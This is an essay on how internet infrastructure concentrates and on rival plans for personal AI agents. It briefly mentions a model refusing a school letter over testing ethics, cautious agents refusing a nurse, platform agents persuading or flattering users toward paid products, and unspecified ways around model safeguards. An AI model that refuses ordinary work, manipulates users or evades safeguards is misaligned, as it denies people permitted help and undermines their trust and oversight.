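She can do without a delivery network until somebody attacks her website. An attacker can overwhelm her server by having thousands of hijacked computers request her pages at once. To withstand this on her own, she would need enough capacity for the largest likely attack, even if her bakery's website gets only fifty visitors a day. A company that protects a million websites can share that capacity among them, because few are attacked at the same moment. According to Quartz, Cloudflare sits in front of 20% of the web and serves more than 80% of the websites that use this kind of service. An 80% share adds 6,400 to the HHI. If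 both percentages describe the same set of websites, though, about three quarters of websites use no such service.

In August 2017 Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi website, after GoDaddy and Google cancelled its domain registration. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told employees that he had woken up in a bad mood and decided to do it, and added that nobody should have that power. The website's owners still had their files and could use the web's protocols, but for a time most people could not reach the site.

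### How far the web is from full dispersal

In *Formalizing Dependence of Web Infrastructure*, Habib, Ruth and colleagues (2025) identified which company served the front page of each of the 10,000 most popular websites in each of 150 countries in May 2023. If a website was served through Cloudflare, they counted Cloudflare rather than the site's underlying host.

They compared each country with an imaginary web in which every website has a host of its own. Their measure, the earth mover's distance, treats the websites as piles of earth and calculates how much work it would take to level them. Suppose a country has ten websites. One host serves six of them, and the other four have separate hosts. Each of the six shares its host with five others, which puts it at a distance of 5/10, and each makes up a tenth of the earth. The total work is 6 × 1/10 × 5/10 = 0.3. If host i serves aᵢ of C websites,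 the general formula is

S = Σ (aᵢ / C)² − 1/C

The sum is the HHI on a scale from 0 to 1, and with 10,000 websites the last term is only 0.0001. The new measure is therefore essentially the HHI with a better justification, and its scores convert directly into HHI points.

Habib and colleagues wanted to replace the usual practice of adding up the largest few shares. Five hosts served 59% of the popular websites in both Azerbaijan and Hong Kong. But the largest host had 42% in Azerbaijan and 33% in Hong Kong, while the second largest had 5% and 12%. The squares of those top two shares add up to about 1,790 points in Azerbaijan and 1,230 in Hong Kong.

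The table gives the results as HHI scores. The figures for domain endings come from an earlier version of the study, *On the Centralization and Regionalization of the Web* (Akiwate, Habib and colleagues, 2024).

| Layer | Average of 150 countries | Least concentrated | Most concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting and delivery | 1,430 | Iran, 412 | Thailand, 3,549 |
| Name servers | 1,380 | Czechia, 392 | Indonesia, 3,758 |
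| Certificates | 2,008 | Taiwan, 1,309 | Slovakia, 3,305 |
| Domain endings | 3,263 | Kyrgyzstan, 1,469 | United States, 5,854 |

By the Justice Department's standard, hosting is moderately concentrated in the average country and highly concentrated in Thailand, where Cloudflare serves 60% of popular websites. Cloudflare is the largest host in every country except Japan, where Amazon leads. Countries where these two companies host a larger share of websites tend to have more concentrated hosting (a correlation of 0.90). The number of hosts in a country makes little difference to concentration. Thailand has 328 hosts and Iran has 444, while the United States has 834 and ranks in the middle.

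Web hosting tends to be less concentrated in countries whose websites use regional hosts. In Iran, the largest host serves only 14% of popular websites. Iranian publishers are still not free, because their government censors the web and can give orders to every host in the country. Turkmenistan also has one of the lowest concentration scores, but a third of its popular websites rely on Russian companies and only 4% on domestic ones, so the country may be exposed to pressure from the Russian government.

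The choice of name servers follows the choice of hosting because companies sell the two together. Cloudflare usually requires customers of its delivery network to use its name servers, so one decision by Alice can determine her provider for both layers.

Domain endings have the highest scores, mainly because 77% of popular websites in the United States use .com and many countries favor their own ending. Akiwate and colleagues point out that the choice of ending has few technical or financial consequences, but it does matter when a registry makes a mistake. On May 5, 2026, the registry for .de published faulty security signatures, and Cloudflare reports that millions of domains became unreachable. Switching to a different host would not have helped their owners avoid this.

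### Why certificates are the extreme case

Websites in the study used more than 12,000 hosts but only 45 certificate authorities, and seven of them covered 98% of websites. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, and DigiCert together covered 57%. Concentration scores varied about half as much between countries as they did for hosting. Slovakia and Czechia have the most concentrated certificates, though their hosting is among the least concentrated in the world.

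This concentration results from browsers' rules more than from cost. A certificate is useless unless browsers accept it, so a few browser makers decide who can be an authority. Google's Chrome alone accounts for about two thirds of the world's browsing, enough to put the HHI for browsers above 4,000. When Western certificate authorities left Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the Russian state set up its own, but the major browsers never accepted it. Russian websites turned to Let's Encrypt and GlobalSign, which was founded in Belgium. As a result, Russia hosts most of its own popular websites but depends on foreign certificates for nearly all of them.

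Browser makers have good reason to be strict. Any authority they trust can issue a certificate for any website, so one careless authority endangers everyone. Habib and colleagues accept in slides for a 2026 talk that this concentration is not necessarily bad. It is mostly harmless for Alice because she can replace her authority in minutes for free, though she has no similar remedy against the browser makers.

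### Whether hosting is still concentrating

*Hosting Industry Centralization and Consolidation* (Zembruzki, Sommese and colleagues, 2021) counted every domain, popular or not, under up to 19 domain endings once a year from 2017 to 2021. Five American companies hosted more than a third of these domains throughout, and their share rose slightly. Under most national endings, however, local companies hosted most domains.

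Google overtook Cloudflare in number of domains in 2021 because about 17 million domains moved from Cloudflare to Google at once. All of them displayed the same placeholder page at a single address, so one company's decision had moved them. An operator can therefore move millions of domains without asking anyone, and a count of domains can include millions of websites that nobody reads.

Habib and colleagues repeated their measurements in May 2025 and reported little overall change, citing a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new scores. That correlation shows that countries kept their relative positions, but it would be just as high if every country had become more concentrated by the same amount. Cloudflare's share rose in all but four countries, by 3.8 percentage points on average. In Brazil it rose from 36% to 46%, which raised the country's HHI from about 1,450 to 2,350. Russia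 became less concentrated as its websites moved to domestic hosts.

Some of this may reflect a change in which websites were popular. Judging from the reported overlap, only about 5,400 of the 10,000 websites in a typical country were on both lists. The evidence therefore suggests a slow increase, but neither study covers the 1990s, when universities and companies commonly ran their own web servers.

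### When a large operator fails

On November 18, 2025, a fault at Cloudflare took down websites around the world, including ChatGPT, Spotify, X and Axios (Axios, *Cloudflare crashed. So did your favorite internet sites*, 2025). People filed more than 3.3 million reports of problems over nearly five hours, according to BetaNews' *2025's biggest internet outages and what caused them*. That figure counts complaints, so it understates how many people the failure affected. Cloudflare (2025) gives a better measure of reach for a failure on December 5 that lasted roughly 25 minutes. It calculated that the affected customers accounted for about 28% of the web traffic it serves.

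Owning a network address did not always keep the service behind it reachable. Some large customers bring their own addresses to Cloudflare instead of using the company's. On February 20, 2026, Cloudflare accidentally withdrew the routes to some of these addresses, which made the services behind them unreachable (Tuber and Trumic 2026, *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*).

Such failures don't show that small hosts are more reliable. Uptime Institute's *Cloud availability improved in 2025* (2026) found that the large cloud companies' overall availability improved that year, although their worst failures became worse. A bakery's own server would probably be down more often, but it would not go down at the same time as everyone else's.

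Failures also don't seem to drive customers away. In 2016, an attack on Dyn, a company that ran name servers, cut people off from Twitter, Netflix and Spotify. A website can protect itself by using two such companies. Yet *Third-party Service Dependencies and Centralization Around the World* (Kumar, Asif and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding that 84.8% of the 100,000 most popular websites depended critically on an outside name-server company in 2020, and that this dependence had grown by 4.7% since 2016.

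### Who handles the world's email

For email, the answer depends on whether one counts domains or people. In *Who's Got Your Mail?* (2021), Enze Liu and colleagues identified the companies that handled mail for popular domains between 2017 and 2021. Google handled mail for 28.5% of these domains and Microsoft for 10.8%, according to *An evidence-based and critical analysis of the Fediverse decentralization promises* (2024). If no other company had a larger share than Microsoft, the HHI, a measure of market concentration, was between 930 and 1,560, which indicates moderate concentration at most. Are We Decentralized Yet? still uses these figures.

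But a count of domains gives gmail.com, with about 1.5 billion accounts, the same weight as a bakery's domain. The 2024 paper also gives newer figures for monthly visits to webmail sites, with 10.88 billion for Gmail and 2.19 billion for Microsoft's live.com. Live.com's visits were 44.8% of the total for a list of webmail sites that left Gmail out. With Gmail added, Gmail's share is about 69%, and the HHI is around 5,000. The true figure is probably lower, because the list omits some other services and website visits miss people who read their mail in an app. Even so, personal email looks far more concentrated than email for organizations.

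Small mail servers have not disappeared. *They Will See Johnny's Message* (2026), a study of encryption in email, found 143,539 domains whose servers let users send mail with new encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Most of the related webmail pages ran on cPanel, a program common among small hosting companies, and the study infers that independent servers had switched the feature on. Microsoft had not adopted it in any of the study's snapshots. This is a counterexample to Marlinspike's view that open systems always lag behind platforms, although much of this adoption may have come from a software update that cPanel's maker sent to thousands of hosts.

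### How spam made reputation a barrier

Email's protocol lets any server send a message to any other, and spammers exploited this. Operators of receiving servers therefore had to guess which senders to trust. Their servers check whether a message comes from the domain it names and whether earlier mail from the same network address was spam.

Suppose Alice sets up her own mail server. Its address has no history, or a bad one if a spammer rented it before her. If she sends 200 messages and one recipient presses the spam button, her complaint rate is 0.5%. Google tells bulk senders to stay below 0.3%. Alice sends too little for that rule to apply, but one complaint in so few messages gives any filter almost no evidence about whether she is a spammer. A company that sends millions of messages a day has a reliable record within hours.

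Wrongly blocking a large server also causes a provider more trouble than wrongly blocking a small one. If Ben's provider blocks Alice's server by mistake, perhaps three of its users will miss a message. If it blocks Gmail, nearly all of them will complain within hours. A large sender can therefore count on the provider to correct the error, while Alice may not even learn that her messages went to spam.

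Larger companies also have an advantage in filtering mail, because a company that sees mail to millions of people can recognize a new spam campaign after the first few thousand copies. Many organizations buy filtering separately from mail hosting. Zoom, for example, appears to have the security company Proofpoint screen its mail before Google stores it, so two companies can read or refuse each incoming message.

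As a compromise, Alice can keep her mailboxes on her own machine and pay an established company to send her outgoing mail. The company can read what she sends and refuse to send it, but it doesn't hold her archive or her address.

If she gives up on the server, she can still take her address to any provider, because it uses her own domain name. She copies her old messages and changes one public entry that tells other servers where to deliver her mail. Someone with a gmail.com address who switches providers has to give every contact, shop and bank a new address, and depends on Google to forward mail sent to the old one.

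### Google Reader and GitHub

RSS is a standard for feeds, files that list a website's newest articles. A reader program checks the feeds someone follows and shows what is new. Google Reader, launched in 2005, became the most popular reader, but Google closed it in July 2013, citing a decline in use. Switching to another reader went about as well as it can. People could download their list of subscriptions and load it into a competitor, and one competitor, Feedly, reported 3 million new users within weeks.

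The feeds survived as well, and podcasts still depend on them. But much of the readership did not come back. Many people had already begun to find articles through Twitter and Facebook, where they could also see what their friends thought. People who already knew what to follow lost little when Google closed Reader, but RSS has no way to suggest a new feed or show who else is reading one, which gave everyone else a reason to go elsewhere.

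Git, the program most developers use to track changes to code, gives everyone who works on a project a full copy of its files and history. No server is necessary, and any copy can replace a lost one. Most public projects are nevertheless on GitHub, which Microsoft has owned since 2018. *Are We Decentralized Yet?* measures this concentration by counting how many code repositories a public archive has saved from each site. The method counts every personal copy of a project separately, so it probably exaggerates the share of sites like GitHub, where making such a copy takes one click.

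Developers went to GitHub for features Git lacks: a profile that other programmers recognize, a search across millions of projects, and a place to report bugs. In November 2025, the makers of the Zig programming language moved their code and its history to Codeberg, a nonprofit host, but left the existing bug reports on GitHub.

### What the open standards preserved

In all four systems, people gathered around functions that the protocol did not provide. Readers moved from feeds to social networks to find content, and people came to rely on Google to find websites. Google had over 90% of searches, according to StatCounter figures in *Google's Chrome Antitrust Paradox* (2024). The need for protection from abuse led websites to use Cloudflare and contributed to the move to large mail providers. Identity mattered most on GitHub. The argument about fixed costs predicts concentration in search,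 spam filtering and protection from attack, but it does not explain concentration in certificates, which are cheap to issue but subject to the browser makers' rules.

The open standards kept Alice free to publish without permission, copy her work, and change hosts or mail providers while keeping her domain name. They did not guarantee that anyone would find her website, that it would survive an attack, or that other servers would accept her mail. These outcomes depend on operators she often cannot replace, because they work for the people she is trying to reach.

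Of the cases examined so far, personal email best fits the claim that decentralized systems recentralize. A few providers have replaced the many institutions that once ran people's accounts, and people who leave usually lose their address. Web hosting fits only in part. It is moderately concentrated in most countries and seems to be growing more so, but a website's owner can still take her domain name and files to another host. The two differ mainly because most website owners pay for a domain name, while most people accept a free email address that belongs to the provider. The protocols have little to do with it, since email works equally well with a domain of one's own.

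## Proposals to give every person an AI of their own

The companies and researchers who propose a personal AI for everyone agree that it should serve its owner's goals, but they disagree about who should run it. People who want one will face a choice similar to that of accepting a free email address, which leaves the provider in control of it.

### Four ways to run a personal AI

A traveler who misses a flight could ask her agent to book another. The agent's model interprets the request and decides what to do next. Its memory contains information about her, such as her calendar and budget. A computer runs the model, and other software connects the model to the airline's website so that the agent can buy the ticket. One company can supply all of this, or the traveler can use several operators and keep some parts at home.

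| Form | Who runs the model | Where the memory is | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hosted by a large company | The company | On the company's servers | Open an account |
| Agent in an encrypted private cloud | A hosting company, on machines it is not supposed to be able to read | On the same machines, encrypted | Choose a host and trust its security |
| Open-weight model on the owner's hardware | The owner | On her own hardware | Buy a powerful enough computer and maintain it |
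| Hybrid | An AI company that rents out its model | On her device or in a store she controls | Look after the memory and decide what to send |

The forms overlap, since an open-weight model can also run in a private cloud.

Encryption is harder for an agent than for a messaging service. WhatsApp's servers can pass on a message without reading it, but in practice a model has to process a request in readable form to answer it. A private cloud can run the model inside protected hardware, but the agent's owner then has to trust that hardware. BuilderNet's members use protected hardware to hide transactions from the people who operate their computers.

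### What Meta promises

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, makes the largest promise. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 10, 2026), he writes that everyone will have an agent that works around the clock on their health, finances, career and relationships. His own agent monitors his sleep, watches him train, plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter and orders the ingredients. He described the goal more briefly a year earlier in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, whose title refers to AI more capable than any human.

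Meta would offer a free version to billions of people and sell extra computing power by auction. Zuckerberg says the auction will guarantee the lowest possible price and direct computing power to whatever people find most valuable. Suppose three people bid $20, $5 and $2 for an hour of computing, and Meta has room for two. The two highest bidders could each pay as little as $2, matching the third bid. The price is low, but the third person goes without, perhaps because she has less money and not because she needs the hour less. Tech Policy Press objects to the plan for this reason. She would still have the free version, so how much she loses depends on how good it is, which Zuckerberg does not say.

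Zuckerberg also promises a fully private mode, in which neither Meta nor any other company could see a person's information or give anyone else access to it. This would be a large change from Meta's existing assistant. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), that assistant's policies let Meta train its AI on nearly every interaction, although Meta had recently added an incognito mode. Zuckerberg does not say whether the private mode would be the default. If people have to turn it on, many probably won't, just as most MetaMask users never change their node provider.

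Zuckerberg also redefines alignment, which usually means making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He says most AI companies use it to enforce one central set of values. His example is a model that refused to help write a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardized testing is unethical. He writes that Meta sees alignment as ensuring that agents "share a person's goals and values, not our company's", within "important legal and safety boundaries".

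The limits on what an agent will do matter as much as the definition. A nurse who asks about fatal drug doses has a legitimate goal, but a cautious company might refuse to let its agent help her. Zuckerberg plans to have Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and check each release against them. That would limit his power but give the nurse no say. Meta and other AI companies all set these limits themselves, so Zuckerberg's disagreement with the others is about how much an agent should refuse.

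He also argues that people will not give sensitive tasks to agents they distrust, so if billions of people use agents, Meta will have solved the problem of aligning them with individuals. The history of other services suggests otherwise. People use Gmail although Google can read their mail, and many used wallets without knowing that these depended on Infura. Wide use shows that people find a service useful, but they could use an agent for years without noticing that it favored its operator's products.

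Some critics accept Zuckerberg's case for dispersing AI but doubt that Meta will do it. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), holds him more responsible than anyone for moving social media from the open web into a closed service. He adds that Zuckerberg began warning about concentrated power just as Meta fell behind in AI. Battelle (2026), in *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, observes that the heads of Microsoft and Palantir had recently warned against trusting Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with so much power. A company that is behind can be right about concentration, but it might drop that position if it took the lead.

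### Agents that represent only their users

*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of AI agent. A platform agent is like a matchmaker, who goes between two parties and may serve her own interests. It belongs to a company that acts as an intermediary between users and sellers, or wants to, and it serves that company. An agent advocate is like a lawyer, who is supposed to represent one client. It represents only its user, and could run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

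They expect platform agents to be worse for users than today's platforms. Targeted advertising relies on statistical guesses, and few people click on any given advertisement. An agent with a close friend's knowledge of a user could find the argument most likely to persuade her. It could also leave out the products of companies that had not paid. Changing agents would be harder than changing websites, because a new agent would lack everything the old one had learned about her.

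Kapoor and colleagues give four reasons why platform agents are the default:

- New technologies tend to take on the shape of the economy they come from, and platforms dominate the digital economy.
- Platforms already have users, whose feedback and working habits help them build better agents.
- They have spent billions on AI models and want a return.
- Newcomers want to become platforms themselves, and the existing ones will try to buy, undercut or obstruct them.

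To change this, they want governments to provide computing power and AI models that no platform owns. They do not think existing open-weight models are a safe foundation, because Meta and Google would probably use their licenses to forbid agents that take revenue from their platforms, and Chinese developers have to follow the Communist Party's rules. Kapoor and colleagues assume few users will build their own agents, but they expect small companies to build them from open models. Open weights could therefore help people who never run anything themselves, by giving them more companies to choose from. This makes the proposal less vulnerable to Marlinspike's point that people don't want to run servers.

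Kapoor and colleagues also want open standards. Agents from different makers would need a common protocol and credentials that show who is accountable for each agent. Clearinghouses would check transactions for fraud and collusion. Kapoor and colleagues do not think clearinghouses would become new platforms, because each would do only one job. There is some reason to doubt this, because the web's certificate authorities also do only one job, yet a few of them dominate. A clearinghouse that could reject an agent would have power over the agent's owner.

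Finally, they want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents and to make sure people can move their data between agents.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that many people may prefer platform agents because they are convenient. They also accept that a company that builds agent advocates has the same profit motive as a platform and could later turn its product into a platform agent. They cite the 2012 paper by Narayanan, Barocas and colleagues on why earlier decentralized projects failed. They answer that agents can get around network effects without a platform's cooperation. For instance, an agent could combine a person's feeds from several social networks or run a group chat for friends who use different messaging services.

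This is an advantage over personal data stores, which depended on application developers to request data from them. But a startup called Power Ventures had already tried to combine people's social networks in one place. Facebook told it to stop and sued. In 2016 an American appeals court ruled that the startup had violated a computer crime law by continuing to access Facebook on its users' behalf. Masnick links to this case when he writes that Zuckerberg would sue out of business anyone who built on top of Facebook. Agent advocates would probably need regulators' protection to do what Kapoor and colleagues describe.

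### Keeping the memory separate from the model

Alex Komoroske, who runs the company Common Tools, accepts that a few companies may run all the models, because models require so much capital and cost less per user at scale. In Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, he argues that the danger comes from letting the same companies store everyone's personal context (what an AI has learned about a person). He criticizes OpenAI for building a memory into ChatGPT that users cannot fully inspect. "A dossier is not for you; it is about you," he writes. He expects a company that profits from attention to build AI that flatters people and later steers them towards sponsored content.

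Komoroske would give each person a space in the cloud as private as their own device, while everyone shared the computers and models. He thinks people should be able to decide who can see or analyze their data, as well as download it, and to change services without losing their history.

The argument about fixed costs supports this division. Training a model costs the same whether ten people use it or a billion, so training is likely to concentrate. An AI's memory of one person is cheap to store, and it does not become more useful to her when a company also stores a million other people's. If she could move it to another model in an afternoon, AI companies would have to compete to keep her.

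But a rented model still has to read whatever parts of her memory a request requires. Unless the model runs on protected hardware, keeping her memory separate from the model helps her leave a company more than it helps her keep secrets from it.

*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (Zhang, Lv et al., 2026) describes a hybrid that would send less personal data to the cloud. An agent on the user's phone would read her calendar, notifications and location, and make the final decisions. If she missed a flight, the agent might ask a cloud service for seats tonight under $300 without sending her calendar. The service would return several flights and explain how each met the request. The agent would discard any that landed too late for her first meeting, and check with her before paying. Companies that opened their booking systems to these agents would in return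 get customers who already knew what they wanted.

Zhang and colleagues warn that whoever supplies the agent could become the next gatekeeper, because the supplier can choose the agent's default settings and determine which services it finds. Two of the paper's authors work for Huawei, which makes phones and would be well placed to supply such an agent. The paper recommends that users be able to inspect and override the agent's preferences, and to change suppliers without losing the agent's memory.

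### Sharing access or sharing power

Zuckerberg thinks AI will be safe if everyone has an agent and people's agents keep one another in check. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for widely distributed AI for decades, supports that goal but not the plan. According to Shimabukuro's (2026) account of reactions to Zuckerberg's essay, which was written with AI assistance, Goertzel argues that users can balance one another's power without sharing control of the system they use. If every agent runs on Meta's machines and under Meta's licenses, people get access but Meta keeps the power. He calls this "home ownership in a company town", where residents may own their houses but one employer controls everything around them.

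If a million people each had an equally capable agent from Meta, the HHI would be 0.01 when calculated from the users' shares of the agents and 10,000 when calculated from the operators' shares.

Trajano and Luyt make much the same objection in the Lowy Institute's *No, Mark Zuckerberg, the future is not (yet) for everyone*, arguing that Meta could make people more capable while strengthening its own position. They recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidized access to Facebook in developing countries by saying everyone deserved such tools. They argue that Facebook benefited most, because it gained new markets.

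The objection is strongest against an agent that one company hosts. A working private mode would prevent Meta from reading what people told their agents, but Meta could still change or withdraw the agents. An open-weight model would reduce Meta's power further, because Meta cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. On the day the essay appeared, Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open model that can run on a personal computer (Fortune, 2026). Fight for the Future (2026), a campaign group that says it has worked to destroy Meta's business model, agreed with Zuckerberg about open-source AI, which it considers vital for preventing oligarchs from controlling everything.

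Meta would still decide whether to release a successor. It had paused its open releases before August 2026, and Zuckerberg promised to resume releasing only "some" models. He writes that even a two-month lead in AI is "incredibly valuable". If he is right, people who kept an old model because Meta had stopped releasing new ones would soon be at a disadvantage.

Zuckerberg could also reply that he wants several leading AI companies, not just his own. If five of them had equal shares, the HHI would be 2,000, and a dissatisfied user could switch to any of the other four. But she would lose what her agent had learned unless she could take its memory with her. Zuckerberg's essay promises privacy and low prices but doesn't mention moving an agent's memory to a competitor. Komoroske's proposal would do more than the private mode to meet Goertzel's objection, because it would let people take that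 memory with them when they leave.

### Whether AI will follow the personal computer

People once used mainframes (large central computers) through terminals that could do nothing on their own. Cheap microprocessors then made it possible to put a whole computer on a desk. Ahn (2026), in *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, an article for the Brookings Institution, expects AI to develop in the same way. Many devices now have chips designed to run AI, and small models are becoming more capable. Ahn expects companies to train the core model and each device to adapt it to its owner, using data that never leaves the device.

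Ahn thinks this would make AI systems more varied and therefore safer to rely on. If every investment firm used the same model, one mistaken assumption could lead them all to make the same bad trade. Agents that learned from different data might make different trades. But if they all started from the same core, they could share its mistakes, so they might vary less than he hopes.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, draws a different lesson from the same history in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026). The Californian hobbyists of the 1970s hoped that computers would free people from large institutions, which required the machines to become small and cheap. AI systems are instead growing larger, because developers make them more capable by using more computing power, data and electricity. Barak worries that the few organizations that can afford these systems could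 capture all the value the systems create.

However, he thinks people, institutions and legislators can still decide how much individual autonomy to give up for efficiency or safety, so the size of the machines does not determine who will have power. He adds that they need to plan for dispersal from the start, because centralized means may not lead to a decentralized future.

Ahn and Barak can both be right about the technology. The computer needed for a particular task can become smaller while the most capable systems become larger. Personal computers spread without ever matching the largest mainframes, because they were good enough for letters and spreadsheets. Booking a flight also requires only a certain level of ability, which a model on a phone or laptop could reach. But in bargaining with a company's agent, the better model may win however good the other one is.

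The personal computer is also a mixed precedent for individual control. By the late 1990s, Microsoft's operating system ran on more than 90% of personal computers, which puts the HHI for that layer above 8,100. Kapoor and colleagues list the hobbyists' challenge to IBM among moments when computing seemed about to decentralize, and they observe that centralizing forces returned each time. But people who bought a computer could keep their files at home and go on using their programs without Microsoft's permission. An open-weight model on the owner's hardware would give her the same kind of control. An agent on Meta's servers would be more like a mainframe terminal, which stopped working whenever the central computer did.

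## Who can read, change or switch off a personal AI

A person can control some layers of a personal AI and depend on operators for the rest. The table shows who usually runs each layer and what they can do to the owner's agent.

| Layer | Usual operator | Read what she tells it | Change how it behaves | Switch it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | An AI company | Only if it also runs the model | Yes, but not in copies people have already downloaded | Not in copies people have already downloaded |
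| Running the model | The same company, a hosting company or the owner | Yes, unless it uses hardware it can't see into | Yes, by substituting another model | Yes |
| Memory | An AI company or the owner | Yes | Yes, by editing or deleting | Yes |
| Access to other services | The websites and apps the agent uses | Whatever the agent enters | Yes, through the text they show it | Yes, on their own service |

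### The company that trains the model

The company that trains a model influences what people can do with it, even if the company never sees their requests, because training shapes how the model interprets a request and whether it carries it out. The operators of earlier systems did not have quite this kind of influence. An email server delivers polite and rude messages in the same way, and a Bitcoin wallet signs whatever payment its owner approves.

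Kapoor and colleagues expect companies to use this power to govern their users. A social network usually removes a forbidden post after it is published, but an agent can refuse to write it. People can trick models into ignoring such limits, but Kapoor and colleagues think the limits still constrain most ordinary users.

Running a model at home doesn't remove the trainer's influence. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is the strongest open-weight model. According to a Korean summary of its launch, *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), Moonshot removed cybersecurity material from the later stages of training so it could release the weights. On the company's own test of exploiting software flaws, the model's score fell from 90.5% to 81.0%. This may have been a sensible precaution, but an administrator who wants to test her own network gets the weaker version wherever she runs it.

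She can retrain her copy, which she couldn't do with a model on someone else's server. Volunteers regularly publish versions of open models that refuse fewer requests. Restoring knowledge the developer left out is harder, because she would need suitable training material. She also can't check what else shaped the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none included the full recipe for its training data.

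Despite the high fixed cost of training, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Amazon all train strong models. People can therefore choose among several companies' values, but hardly anyone could afford to train a model with their own values.

### How far behind the open models are

People who want a model that nobody can take back have to accept a less capable one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones. He took each open model's score on an index that combines several tests and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score.

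Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model, had reached Kimi's score 64 days before Moonshot released Kimi's weights on November 4. No better open model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Other measures mostly give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI found that the most capable open models had been four months behind on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests. Open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with secret questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar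 work.

Mozilla estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a person. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long. If the best closed model can manage a job that would take a person 12 hours, the best open one can manage a job of about 7 hours. Most people's errands are much shorter than that, so many people would lose little by choosing an open model for their agent.

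### What a home computer can run

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but hardly anyone can run it at home. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives the size of the 2.8-trillion-parameter model as about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed to half a byte per parameter. New home computers designed for AI typically have 128 gigabytes of memory, according to *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026), so even the compressed version would barely fit in the combined memory of eleven of them.

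*Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) describes what a determined individual can do with local models. Hegghammer, an academic who studies jihadi propaganda, wanted to process it without sending it to a company. In 2024 he spent £1,500 on two used graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory in total. By October 2026 the strongest model they could run at a decent speed had 27 billion parameters, about a hundredth of Kimi's size. He judges it better than any ChatGPT model from before 2025 and thinks it could probably do 70% of the tasks he gives to agents. But he often can't tell in advance which tasks those are, so he hesitates to use it for anything important and urgent.

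An Epoch AI analysis with data through August 2025 found that models running on a single gaming graphics card that cost under $2,500 matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier. Hegghammer says the gap widened later that year, when tool use became crucial and many small models struggled with it. Agents on home computers therefore probably lag the best models by close to twelve months or more.

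Hegghammer now uses a large open model for almost everything, but he rents it from independent data centers. Such models cost him a tenth to a twentieth as much as the leading closed ones, while a machine able to run the largest at home would cost £30,000 to £40,000. He went back to an operator because of cost and quality. The claim that people won't run servers doesn't explain his choice, since he was willing to buy and maintain hardware.

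He is still better off than someone who rents a closed model. Several companies can host the same open model, so if one raises its price or refuses him, he can switch to another and get the same behavior.

### When a government orders a model withdrawn

On June 12, 2026, the U.S. government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most advanced models, for all foreign nationals. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order applied inside and outside the United States. It also covered some of Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company shut off both models for every customer.

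Anthropic said the government issued the order because it was worried about a way to get around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, according to a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The government lifted the order on June 30, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access the next day, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026).

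Suppose Alice had an agent built on Fable 5 that was halfway through disputing a hospital bill. The agent would have lost its model for almost three weeks, with no time to prepare. She could have switched to one of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed available. The order would not have affected her saved conversations or documents. But she couldn't have finished any work that only the stronger model could do, and instructions she had refined for one model might have worked less well with another. If her software could not change models automatically, the dispute would have stopped until she noticed.

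The order named one company's models, so she could also switch to a competitor's. Switching would not help if an order covered every large American AI company, just as switching between Infura and Alchemy did not help people reach Tornado Cash's website. An open-weight model would give her more protection, because the government can't recall a copy from her computer. It could still tell American hosting companies to stop running the model for other people.

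The order also cut off far more people than intended. An AI company could cut off fewer people under such an order by checking every user's nationality, but Alice would then have to prove who she was before using her agent.

### Computing that the operator cannot read

Private inference means running a model in such a way that the operator of the computer cannot read the requests or the answers. In its most common form it works like this:

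1. The operator runs the model inside a protected part of a processor, which encrypts what it keeps in memory.
2. Before sending anything, Alice's phone asks the processor for a signed report containing a digital fingerprint of the software it is running.
3. The phone checks the signature, and compares the fingerprint with a public list of software versions that outsiders can inspect.
4. If both are correct, the phone encrypts her request so that only the protected software can open it. The answer comes back in the same way.

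Apple has used a version of this for some AI features since 2024. Moxie Marlinspike built his AI assistant, Confer, on the same principle, in keeping with his advice for web3.

Alice still has to trust several parties. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signature and could vouch for a false one. Somebody has to inspect the published software, because a matching fingerprint shows which version is running, not whether it is harmless. The operator also usually supplies the phone app that performs the checks.

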